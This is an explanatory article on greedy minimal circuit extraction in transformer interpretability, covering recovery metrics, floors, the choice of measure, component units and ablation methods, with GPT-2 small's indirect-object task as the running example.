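# Greedy minimal circuit extraction: finding the fewest model components that recover a target output, and what such a set shows

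## What the procedure does, and the ideas it rests on

Greedy minimal circuit extraction finds a small group of parts inside a neural network that can produce a chosen output almost as strongly as the whole network does. A researcher ranks the parts by how much the output weakens without each one, switches them all off, and then switches them back on from the top of the ranking until a fixed share of the original output, often 80 or 90 percent, has returned. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies which internal computations produce a model's behaviour. Researchers apply it mostly to transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models.

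### From prompt to logit

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in the terms most circuit research now uses. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum that passes through every layer. Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). A head moves information from one token's position to another, while an MLP block works on each position separately. Both take the stream's current contents as input ("read from" the stream) and add their result back to it ("write to" the stream).

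After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by a matrix, the unembedding, and this yields one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A standard function, the softmax, then converts them into probabilities. If x₀ is the initial vector at the last position and c₁ to cₙ are the outputs that the heads and MLP blocks add there, then, apart from a rescaling step just before the end,

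logits = W (x₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ),

where W is the unembedding matrix. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the logits in the same way, as a linear projection of the summed component outputs.

The formula writes a logit as a sum with one term for each component, but the terms depend on one another. A head in layer 9, for example, takes as its input a stream that already contains the output of layers 0 to 8, so removing an early head also changes many of the later terms. The effect of removing a component is therefore the loss of its own term plus the changes its absence causes downstream. The formula doesn't give those downstream changes, so measuring them requires running the model with the component removed.

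### A prompt to work with

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong one is "John". GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in all. It is tiny by present standards, which helps when a method has to rerun the model for every part it removes.

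Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences, and the model preferred the right name 99.3 percent of the time. A logit difference is the logarithm of the odds between two tokens, so 3.56 means odds of about 35 to 1 for "Mary" over "John". *IBCircuit* (2026) still used the same prompt and measure four years later, and they are the running example below.

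### The vocabulary

A component is any part of the model that the researcher keeps or removes as a unit. It is usually an attention head or an MLP block, and sometimes a single neuron or a connection between two parts. To ablate a component is to replace its output with an uninformative value. That value may be zero, the component's average output over many prompts, or its output on a different prompt, such as one with the names changed. The retained set is the components that the researcher leaves intact while ablating all the other candidates.

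With every candidate ablated, the measured quantity does not have to be zero. The initial vector still reaches the unembedding, and so does anything the researcher never counted as a candidate. The value that remains is the floor. Recovery is the share of the distance from the floor to the full model's value that a retained set S restores:

recovery(S) = (value with S retained − floor) / (value of the full model − floor).

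In an invented example, the full model gives "Mary" a lead of 3.5, ablating all heads lowers the lead to 0.5, and retaining some set of heads brings it back to 2.9. Recovery is then (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5), or 80 percent. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how four models represent the difference between living and lifeless things, uses a formula of this form and accepts a circuit once recovery reaches a threshold of 85 percent.

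Leaving out the floor can make a result look much better. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyzes a small transformer that sorts simulated particle collisions into two classes, and reports that a single attention head reached 88.6 percent of the full model's score. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.979 for the full model and 0.5 for pure guessing, so guessing already reaches 51 percent of the full score. With 0.5 as the floor, the head recovers about 77 percent, which is still impressive for one head out of sixteen but below the usual thresholds.

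Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph, with components as nodes and their interactions as edges, and define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. A retained set that reaches the recovery threshold has only been shown to be a sufficient subset, meaning that it was enough under one kind of ablation, one measure and one collection of prompts. Calling it a circuit adds a claim about how the intact model produces the behaviour.

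### The five steps

1. Fix a measure of the output, such as the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and a collection of prompts on which to average it.
2. Fix the list of candidate components and the kind of ablation.
3. Score the components: ablate each one alone, leave the rest of the model intact, and record how far the measure falls.
4. Sort the components from the largest fall to the smallest.
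5. Ablate every candidate, then restore them one at a time from the top of the list, computing the recovery after each addition, and stop as soon as it meets the threshold.

The procedure outputs a prefix set, which is the first k components of the ranking, where k is the smallest number that reaches the threshold. It is called "greedy" because it takes the best-looking option at each step and never reverses a choice. People accept this crude method because the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have 2¹⁴⁴ possible subsets, a 44-digit number and far too many to test. The five steps need at most 290 measurements: 144 to score the heads, up to 144 to add them back, one for the intact model and one for the floor.

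This procedure has no single founding paper and no settled name. It is a family of closely related methods, and researchers often describe the one they used in a paragraph of an appendix. The closest published match to the five steps is in *Explaining the Explainer* (van Breda and Acar, 2026), a study of a transformer that writes equations to fit data. Van Breda and Acar replaced the activations of all the components, restored components in order of individual effect, and stopped when the score met a preset level. When they used averages as the replacement values, restoring the first 50 components did not improve the score, and it reached the preset level only when they had restored nearly the whole model. The procedure therefore does not guarantee a small set of components.

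Related methods differ in what counts as a component, how components are ranked, and whether they are added or removed. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, ranked connections instead of heads, estimated the scores from gradients to save computing time, and searched for the smallest number of top-ranked connections that kept 80 percent of the model's performance. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) adds heads in layer order, from early to late, while holding all other heads at their averages. The algorithm in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) starts from the full set, repeatedly removes the element whose loss increases the model's error least, and stops when the next removal would push the error over a set limit. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable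 circuits* also searches for the smallest circuit that achieves a given error.

### Eight heads for an acronym

*How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, by García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), is a good early example of the adding step. They prompted GPT-2 small with three-word phrases, each followed by an opening bracket, which the model should continue with the initials, as in "CEO" for "The Chief Executive Officer". To rule out memorised acronyms, they built 800 nonsense phrases, such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper". For each of the three letters, they measured the logit of the correct capital minus the logit of the strongest wrong one. This difference averaged 2.22 in the intact model.

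They then ablated every attention head by setting its output to its average over the dataset. The logit differences went negative, so the model could no longer do the task, as a usable baseline requires. Next they restored heads progressively. Restoring only head 8.11 (layer 8, head 11, counting from zero) raised the difference for the third letter from about −1 to about 2, which changed the odds from almost 3 to 1 against the correct letter to about 7 to 1 in favour of it. The difference kept rising as they restored more heads, and with eight heads, roughly 5 percent of the total, it reached the level of the complete model.

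This was only a partial run of the five steps, because García-Carrasco and colleagues had already identified their eight heads. To find them, they ran the model on altered prompts, with a word or an earlier letter swapped, transplanted the resulting activations into the normal run one component at a time, and noted where performance dropped. They then added the heads back to check that list, with no threshold for when to stop. They still drew the curve the procedure relies on, which plots the output against the number of restored components.

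### Where the method came from

Researchers were ranking model components by importance before they became interested in mechanism. In 2019, two groups studied how many attention heads a trained model could lose, largely because smaller models take less compute to run. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) gave every head an importance score and removed the lowest-scoring heads first, explicitly to avoid a combinatorial search. They could remove about 20 percent of the heads from a translation model and 40 percent from BERT, a language model from Google, before performance dropped noticeably. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) learned which heads to prune during training. They removed 38 of a translation model's 48 encoder heads, which lowered its score on BLEU, the usual translation measure, by 0.15 points.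 The heads with recognisable linguistic functions were pruned last.

Circuit research had a different aim and, at first, a much slower method. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, identifying the heads that affected the output directly, then the heads that affected those, and examining how each group behaved. They found 26 heads in seven classes and described what each class does. They also proposed testing circuits for faithfulness, completeness and minimality, and most later work has adopted these tests in some form.

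Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) combined the pruning work and the circuit work in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They observed that circuit researchers repeatedly chose a behaviour and a measure, divided the model into units, and then removed as many units as possible by trial. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the removal. It works from the output towards the input and deletes each connection whose removal changes the model's predictions by less than a set amount. On a task about comparing years, it kept 68 of 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. For comparison, Conmy and colleagues also adapted the 2019 head-importance score, keeping the k highest-ranked heads and ablating the rest. The heads kept this way form a prefix set, although the paper doesn't use that term and varies k over its whole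 range instead of stopping at a threshold.

### Small sets and mechanisms

Tigges and colleagues define a circuit as the minimal subgraph of a model that is faithful to the model's behaviour on a task. This common and convenient definition combines minimality and faithfulness, and the five steps do not establish either.

The procedure does not guarantee that the set it finds is the smallest. It ranks the components once, before restoring any of them, and never tests a set that skips a high-ranking component in favour of two lower ones. It may therefore return eight heads when five would be enough. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger* added heads back to test whether six were sufficient, and states that it did not test whether six was the minimum.

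The other claim is that the set is the mechanism, meaning the parts the intact model uses and the way it uses them. A very small set can pass the test without being the mechanism at all. *FlyHack* (2026) describes greedy searches in models of an insect's visual system for connections that reproduce the direction of motion the full model detects. When the ablation replaced each connection's signal with its average over the same stimulus, the search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of only 4.5 connections. Only 3 of those 16 sets contained any path from the light-sensing cells to the output. The averages were leaking information about the stimulus. When the ablation used zeros instead, no greedy set of up to 60 connections passed in any of the ten models.

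Even when nothing leaks, more than one set may pass the test. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five language models. They found that circuits with different connections within the same model appeared to carry out the same computation. If several sets pass, the one a greedy search returns depends partly on how the search was set up, including which number was chosen as the target.

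## Choosing the number to be recovered

The first of the five steps is to choose a measure of the output. The choice affects which components rank highest, where the floor lies and when the search stops, and the same set of heads can recover nearly all of one measure and none of another. Researchers mostly use five measures: the raw target logit (the score of "Mary" alone), the logit difference, probability, accuracy and KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right token comes first, and KL divergence measures how far the whole predicted distribution lies from the intact model's.

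### Why recovery needs a floor

Let m(S) be the measure when only the set S is retained, m(none) its value when every candidate is ablated, and m(all) its value in the intact model. A useful score should be 0 for the empty set, 1 for the full model, and proportional to the progress between them. Only one straight line passes through those two points:

R(S) = (m(S) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none)).

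This is the recovery formula from the previous section. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing circuit-finding methods, scores circuits with the same ratio. The simpler alternative is the raw share, m(S) / m(all), which uses zero as the floor whether or not the model's score ever falls that low.

Suppose the target logit is 15 in the full model and 12 with every candidate ablated. The raw share of the empty set is then 12/15, or 80 percent, and a search with an 80 percent threshold would stop before adding a single component. If f is the floor as a fraction of the full value, the two scores are related by

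raw share = f + (1 − f) × R,

which here is 0.8 + 0.2R. A set that keeps 90 percent of the raw logit has therefore covered only half the distance from the floor.

R is unstable when ablating everything barely changes the measure, because the denominator is then close to zero. The floor also depends on what replaces the ablated outputs, so a recovery figure means little unless the researcher states the kind of ablation.

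### What the raw logit misses

Subtracting the floor does not rescue the raw target logit. In the following invented case, "Mary" and "John" are the only tokens that matter.

| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 15 | 11 | 4 | 98% |
| Every candidate ablated | 12 | 12 | 0 | 50% |
| A small set retained | 15 | 15 | 0 | 50% |

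The retained set recovers 100 percent of the target logit but none of the logit difference, because the competitor's logit has risen to equal the target's. Both logits are 3 higher than in the fully ablated model. The softmax divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials, so adding the same constant to every logit changes no probability. The model therefore makes the same predictions with this set retained as it does with every candidate ablated.

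Something similar happened when van Breda and Acar searched an equation-writing transformer for a circuit that makes it write a logarithm. They scored candidates by a normalised logit for the logarithm token. The winning circuit scored 0.23, against 0.31 for the full model, but the logarithm was never its first choice. It was the second choice 96 percent of the time.

The subtractions in the recovery formula would remove the added constant if it were the same in every run, but ablation changes it, partly through the rescaling step just before the logits. That step divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing components usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and all the logits grow in magnitude together.

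*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) reports that the average target logit in GPT-2 is −77.8. The share of the raw logit recovered is therefore meaningless, since a set that raised the logit to −70 would score 90 percent even though the logit would be higher than in the full model. Suppose that an ablation makes every logit 10 percent larger in magnitude. The target falls from −77.8 to about −85.6, which looks like serious damage. But a rival that started 3.5 lower falls further, so the target's lead grows from 3.5 to 3.85. Rescaling changes the lead by only 0.35, compared with almost 8 for the raw logit, and it can't reverse the sign of the lead.

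Oskin therefore measures damage by the margin, which is the target logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens. On GPT-2, the drop in the raw target logit and the change in the margin differed on whether a removal helped or hurt the prediction in up to 45 percent of cases. Measured by the raw logit, removing more components sometimes seemed to do less damage. On a model with the same architecture that Oskin trained from scratch, the two measures differed in only 3 percent of cases at the typical number of removals, so a researcher who tested the raw logit only on that model would have found little wrong with it.

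### Adding up contributions

Oskin also computed the terms that add up to a logit, one for each MLP neuron and each attention channel (one number in a head's output). In the model trained from scratch, a median of 53 terms accounted for 90 percent of the components' total contribution to the target logit. This total properly excludes the initial embedding as a floor, and it lets positive and negative terms cancel. When Oskin instead used 90 percent of the sum of the terms' absolute values, the median rose to 23,971. "Ninety percent of the logit" is therefore ambiguous unless the total is specified.

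Oskin then removed the top 4, 16 and 64 components and compared the fall in the target logit with the sum of the terms removed. The fall was only 42, 50 and 47 percent of that sum, so adding up contributions overstated the effect of removing them by about a factor of two. According to Oskin, the remaining components compute something different once the others are gone and make up the rest. The rescaling may also account for some of the shortfall, since these figures are in raw logits.

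Any large enough disturbance lowers a logit, so Oskin also reports specificity, which is the fall in the target logit divided by the average absolute change in the other logits. A uniform shift would score 1. With 64 components removed, ranking by signed contribution scored 5.5. Ranking by absolute contribution scored 3.2, because it also picks out components that were lowering the target logit, and ranking by activation size scored 2.7.

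### What the other measures hide

The logit difference removes any constant shared by the two logits, and it also excludes some components that a researcher would rather leave out. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a head that raises the logits of all names. This head helps the model produce some name but doesn't help it choose between "Mary" and "John", so its effect counts in full toward the raw logit but cancels out in the difference.

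The logit difference, however, covers only two tokens. If "Mary" leads "John" by 4 while "the" leads both, the difference is large even though the model writes "the". Oskin's margin would reveal this, but its competitor can change from one run to the next, which makes two margins harder to compare. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, also point out that the difference can rise because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong one's fell. When the disrupted model strongly favours the wrong name, any intervention that damages the model will tend to lower that name's logit and so raise the difference. They recommend checking the individual logits too, but when measures disagree they trust the logit difference most.

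Probability has a natural meaning and doesn't change when the same constant is added to every logit. But it responds very unevenly to changes in the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. A greedy search that adds components one at a time would credit most of the recovery to whichever component it added where probability rises steeply with the logit.

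Probability also can't fall below zero, which can hide components that work against the answer. Wang and colleagues had found two heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10, that push the correct name down. Zhang and Nanda looked for them by running the model on an altered sentence and restoring one head's original output at a time. The correct name had a probability of only 0.03 in the altered run, so no head could lower it by more than that. Their cut-off for detecting a negative head was a fall of 0.027, so they missed head 11.10, which lowered the probability by 0.022. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability fell to 0.0005 and they detected neither head using probability, but they still detected both using the logit difference.

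Accuracy is the most abrupt of the five measures. A component that lifts the right answer from tenth place to second gets no credit, and a component that then lifts it to first gets all the credit. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide for ranking components, but it is a better final check because it directly measures whether the model still gives the right answer.

KL divergence takes in every token. If p is the intact model's distribution and q is the distribution with only S retained, then

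KL(S) = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t)),

where the sum runs over all tokens t. It is zero only when the two distributions match. A lower value is better, so the measure to put into the recovery formula is its negative, which gives

R(S) = 1 − KL(S) / KL(none).

Recovery on this measure can never exceed 100 percent, and the measure doesn't require specifying a competing answer. Conmy and colleagues found it the least flawed of the measures they tried. Its weakness is that it covers every token, so it penalises a set for failing to reproduce preferences among tokens unrelated to the task.

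Small divergences are also vulnerable to rounding error. They come from subtracting nearly equal numbers, so the error can be larger than the divergence itself. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) rescored the connections of GPT-2 small on two tasks and a sample of GPT-2 medium's connections on one of those tasks. At standard precision, between 19 and 59 percent of the scores were negative or more than 10 percent off. These errors were among the smallest scores and barely changed the top of the ranking, so they matter little to a search that needs only the strongest components. At half precision, the errors also affected the top of the ranking. On GPT-2 medium, only 38 percent of the 1,000 highest-scoring connections belonged there. Computing the divergence directly from the logits removed nearly all of these errors.

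Using several measures at once is sensible, but they can all be wrong about which of two circuits is better. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that automated methods had found for four language-model tasks. They judged the better circuit mainly by how often it gave the intact model's answer on new prompts. When activations from other prompts served as replacements, the worse circuit scored better on KL in 18.0 percent of pairs, on the logit difference in 16.4 percent and on the difference in probability in 17.6 percent. Across three kinds of ablation, the worse circuit scored better on all three measures in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons. The two circuits' agreement with the intact model differed by five percentage points or more in only 144 of those. This agreement is itself a form of accuracy and can change abruptly,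 so some of the apparent mistakes may reflect answers that were nearly tied.

### Recovery above 100 percent

Heads like 10.7 and 11.10 create a problem for every measure on which a higher score counts as better. For example, if two components each raise the lead of "Mary" by 3, a third lowers it by 3, and their effects add up, the full model's lead is 3 above the floor. Keeping only one of the helpful components recovers 100 percent of that, and keeping only the two helpful ones recovers 200 percent.

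A greedy search is especially prone to this problem. Removing the harmful component raises the lead, so the search ranks it at the bottom and passes its threshold long before reaching it. The resulting small set gets the right answer without the harmful component that opposes that answer in the intact model. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a researcher can appear to have recovered everything after finding only half the helpful components, and they call the problem unsolved.

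The excess can be large. Conmy and colleagues ran an early version of their algorithm that maximised the logit difference on the "Mary" and "John" task. Within a single run, the difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, against about 3.55 for the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. In other experiments it went above 15. Van Breda and Acar saw the same effect when they selected a circuit for accuracy. It put the logarithm first 66 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for the full model.

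Whether recovering 150 percent of the model's value counts as success depends on the aim. *MIB* treats finding components that help with the task and matching the model's behaviour as separate goals, and scores them separately. Someone who wants a sufficient subset may be content with 150 percent, but someone who wants to explain the model should treat it as an error of 50 percentage points. One remedy is to penalise deviation from the model's value in either direction, but Conmy and colleagues found this unstable in practice. Once the retained set overshot, their algorithm started discarding components that it would otherwise have kept. KL divergence avoids overshooting because it is lowest when the retained set's output distribution matches the intact model's.

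### Averaging over prompts

Overshooting on one prompt can also hide failure on another. If a set recovers 150 percent on one prompt and 10 percent on a second, the average is 80 percent. The set then passes an 80 percent threshold even though it overshoots by 50 points on the first prompt and falls 90 points short on the second.

The result also depends on whether the measure is averaged over prompts before or after dividing. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) and *A Implies B* (2024), a study of logical reasoning in language models, both average over prompts first and then compute one ratio. The alternative is to compute a ratio for each prompt and average the ratios. Suppose the full model scores 2 points above the floor on the first prompt and 4 points above it on the second, and the set restores 3 points (150 percent) and 0.4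 points (10 percent). Averaging first gives 3.4/6, or 57 percent. If the two distances are swapped and each prompt's percentage stays the same, the set restores 6 points and 0.2 points, and averaging first gives 103 percent. Averaging the ratios gives 80 percent in both cases.

Averaging before taking the ratio gives more weight to prompts on which the ablation does more damage. Averaging the ratios weights prompts equally, but a single prompt on which the full model barely rises above the floor can produce a very large percentage and dominate the mean. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable-seeming changes in how researchers measure a circuit often change its score significantly. A plot of recovery for each prompt would show both the 150 and the 10, and it needs no extra runs of the model.

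## Choosing the components and the way of removing them

The second step sets the candidate components and the kind of ablation. Both affect the size of the resulting set, so a result such as "26 heads" or "400 connections" means little unless both are stated.

### What a count of components counts

The number of candidates in GPT-2 small depends heavily on the unit.

| Unit | Candidates in GPT-2 small |
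|---|---|
| MLP blocks | 12 |
| Attention heads | 144 |
| Attention heads at each of the 14 tokens of the "Mary" and "John" prompt | 2,016 |
| Connections, with one input per head | about 11,600 |
| Connections, with three inputs per head | about 32,500 |
| MLP neurons | 36,864 |

The two counts of connections differ because some researchers treat a head's queries, keys and values as three inputs and others treat them as one. The head computes all three from the residual stream. Queries and keys determine which positions it attends to, and values determine what it copies from them. Under either count, the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components, because each component can feed every later one.

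Components that are not candidates for removal stay active and are left out of the count. Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads runs with all 12 MLP blocks intact, so it shows only that the heads are enough when combined with those blocks. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, made blocks, heads and neurons all candidates and trained a mask to choose among them. On the "Mary" and "John" task they removed half of the MLP blocks, 76 percent of the heads and 60 to 74 percent of the units inside the MLP blocks, and accuracy was still 95.8 percent. Edge Pruning, an earlier method that selects connections, had removed no MLP blocks, but its circuit matched the full model's predictions more closely, with a KL divergence of 0.17 against 0.47.

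### Neurons and learned features

Inside an MLP block, one matrix expands the input into a longer list of numbers, a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, and another matrix turns the results, called neuron activations, into the block's output. Circuit researchers have mostly avoided using neurons as circuit components because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many have instead used sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that express activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary.

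Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons work much better as circuit components than earlier comparisons had suggested. Those comparisons used the coordinates of the block's output, where the second matrix has already mixed the neurons together, while Arora and Wu's team used the neuron activations themselves. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, where the model should continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". They scored every unit with a gradient method, kept the k highest and replaced the rest with averages. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. With a better scoring method, neurons also matched the learned features, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness.

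The 200 units are a tiny share of the model's MLP neurons, which number about 459,000, though Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two units. Attention was not a candidate in this comparison, so it worked normally throughout. They say that such circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily. On a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, their search returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 by hand to draw the circuit.

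A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations imperfectly, so a researcher who uses its learned features as components instead of neurons has to decide what to do with the reconstruction error. Keeping the error in the circuit adds a unit that has no interpretation.

### Components at particular positions

An attention head may be useful only at one token position, such as the second "John", but most automatic methods add up a component's scores over all positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which this sum misleads. A connection that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another totals 0 and drops to the bottom of the ranking. A connection that scores 1.5 at two positions totals 3, so it ranks above one that scores 2 at a single position and 0 elsewhere.

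On GPT-2 small, cancellation changed 17.1 percent of the top 1 percent of connections, compared with 3.9 percent from ordinary variation between samples of prompts. On the task of comparing years, position-specific circuits needed orders of magnitude fewer connections than circuits that ignore positions to reach similar faithfulness. Part of this difference comes from how connections are counted, since a circuit that ignores positions must keep each connection at every position.

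Positions are easy to use when all prompts have the same length and structure. For other prompts, Haklay and colleagues label spans of text by their role, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject.

### What to put in a component's place

Kinds of ablation differ only in the value that they write over a component's output before the later layers carry on.

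Suppose a head outputs a single number, 11 on half of the prompts and 9 on the other half. The head then adds a constant 10, plus or minus 1 depending on the prompt.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with 0. This removes the part that depends on the prompt, but also the constant part, which later layers learned to rely on in training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component.

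Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference prompts, usually computed separately at each token position. Here that average is 10. The replacement removes information that varies among the prompts but keeps what they share. For sentences about Mary and John, the shared part may include the information that a name comes next. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names. Because no name is repeated, these sentences have no right answer that the average could leak.

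Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on one other prompt, so either 9 or 11. This keeps the constant and uses a value that the model does produce. But the value can also carry false information, since a 9 in place of an 11 gives the later layers information from a different sentence. Often the other prompt is a copy of the original with only the crucial words changed, which also preserves everything the two prompts have in common.

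If the head's output has mean μ and variance σ², the average squared distance between the true output and its replacement is

- μ² + σ² for zero ablation, or 101 in the example,
- σ² for mean ablation, or 1,
- 2σ² for resampling from an unrelated prompt, or 2.

A replacement value close to the head's usual outputs can still disrupt the model. The later layers have only ever received 9 or 11 from this head, so they may handle a 10 badly.

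The choice of ablation can even change which circuit is correct. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes, at each position, the share of characters so far that are x's. One connection, from the input to an attention head, carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling leaves this information unchanged and the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the information, so the circuit has to include the connection. Conmy and colleagues had searched for this circuit by resampling but compared their results with the correct circuit for zero ablation. When the search and the reference circuit used the same ablation, and both worked on connections, all three algorithms tested found the circuit perfectly.

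### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage from removing a component. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the prompt, and only this loss measures how much the component mattered. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement itself, when it makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or creates a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

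Their method looks for the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(model with the component set to a, full model)],

where E is the average over prompts and L measures how far the two outputs differ. They start from the component's mean and adjust it by gradient descent. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do better on average. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, and the average loss of a mixture can't be lower than the loss of its best member.

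On the "Mary" and "John" task, the loss from optimally ablating the median head or MLP block was 33 percent of the loss from mean ablation, 18 percent of that from resampling and 11 percent of that from zero ablation. Li and Janson argue that the rest of the loss from those methods was spoofing. They then searched for circuits under each kind of ablation. At 1,000 connections, the optimal-ablation circuit had a KL divergence 32 percent lower than the best circuit found with matched prompts, 62 percent lower than with mean ablation and 88 percent lower than with resampling from unrelated prompts. Its divergence was lower at every size they plotted, so a search that stops at a fixed loss would need fewer connections with optimal ablation.

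Optimal ablation chooses its constants to lower the loss, so a lower loss alone is not evidence for the method. Li and Janson make a better argument using Wang and colleagues' hand-built circuit. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29 percent lower than the hand-built one. Under the other methods, automatically found circuits with fewer connections had losses 84 to 85 percent lower, which would mean that the hand-built circuit was very poor. This argument will convince anyone who already trusts that circuit.

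Later results are less favourable. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that the same circuit recovered 95.6 percent of the logit difference with mean ablation, 90.6 percent with optimal ablation and 64.4 percent with resampling. The paper also tested whether the circuit repeats the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts, and the circuit did the same on 15.2 percent of those under mean ablation and 10.0 percent under optimal ablation. Resampling gave 40.6 percent, but it also cut agreement on the prompts the model gets right from 99.5 to about 91 percent. With only two names to choose from, a circuit that makes more mistakes will match more of the model's mistakes by chance.

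### The 87 percent circuit, tested again

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit kept 87 percent of the full model's logit difference, with no floor subtracted. They ablated whole heads by replacing their outputs with mean values, and left each circuit head intact only at the token positions where it was supposed to act. Miller and colleagues varied these choices.

Resampling instead of averaging lowered the score, as did ignoring token positions. A larger set of reference prompts raised it steadily. The version of the test closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed ablates connections instead of heads and specifies token positions. It gave the most awkward result, a median score well over 100 percent. They had described their circuit as particular connections between particular heads, but ablating heads leaves every other connection between the retained heads in place. Cutting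 those extra connections increased the lead of the right name, so on balance they must have been reducing it.

In GPT-2 small, keeping one head in the first layer retains 409 outgoing connections: 396 to the inputs of later heads, 12 to MLP blocks and one to the output. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared accuracy on their copying task in two tests. The first kept only the selected connections, and the second kept every outgoing connection of any component that had at least one selected connection. Accuracy was between 22 and 85 percentage points higher in the second test, with the largest gap in the largest model, which has 1.4 billion parameters.

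The 85 points come from a core made up of only the connections that the search had selected for every range of word frequencies. In the largest model, this core was badly incomplete and solved few prompts by itself. The complete circuits for that model already reached 88 percent accuracy with only their selected connections, so extra connections could have added at most 12 points. The inflation is thus greatest for incomplete sets, for which a strict test matters most.

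Miller's team found that the stricter test raised the score, while Bayat Makou's team found that it lowered the score. These results are compatible because extra connections can push the model toward or away from the right answer. A logit difference can also exceed the full model's value, whereas accuracy that is already near 100 percent has little room to rise.

### One operator, 47 to 84 components

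Van Breda and Acar compared replacement values on their equation-writing transformer, using an evolutionary search instead of a greedy one. For mean replacement, they averaged activations over 1,000 equations. For resampling, they swapped the operator under study in each equation for each unrelated alternative and averaged the activations over the altered versions. In a third variant, they swapped in only the most closely related operator, such as an exponential for a logarithm. The results for the logarithm were as follows.

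| Replacement | Circuit selected for | Components | Logarithm ranked first by the circuit | Logarithm in the top three with everything ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Accuracy | 50 | 66% | 12% |
| Mean | Logit | 47 | 0% | 12% |
| Resample | Accuracy | 84 | 26% | 54% |
| Resample | Logit | 47 | 23% | 54% |
| Closest relative | Accuracy | 70 | 24% | 33% |

Two of the circuits have 47 components, but only one of them ever puts the logarithm first, which the full model does 31 percent of the time, so circuits of the same size may not behave alike. Van Breda and Acar say the resampled circuits are larger because the replacement values come from equations without a logarithm, which leaves the retained components more to do.

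They recommend mean ablation, which gave smaller circuits, passed their tests more often and took less compute. In the last column, mean ablation also erased the logarithm more thoroughly, which supports their recommendation in this case. But it failed for addition and multiplication. Both are so common in the data that the model defaults to them when its components are replaced by their means, so the researchers used only resampling for these two operators.

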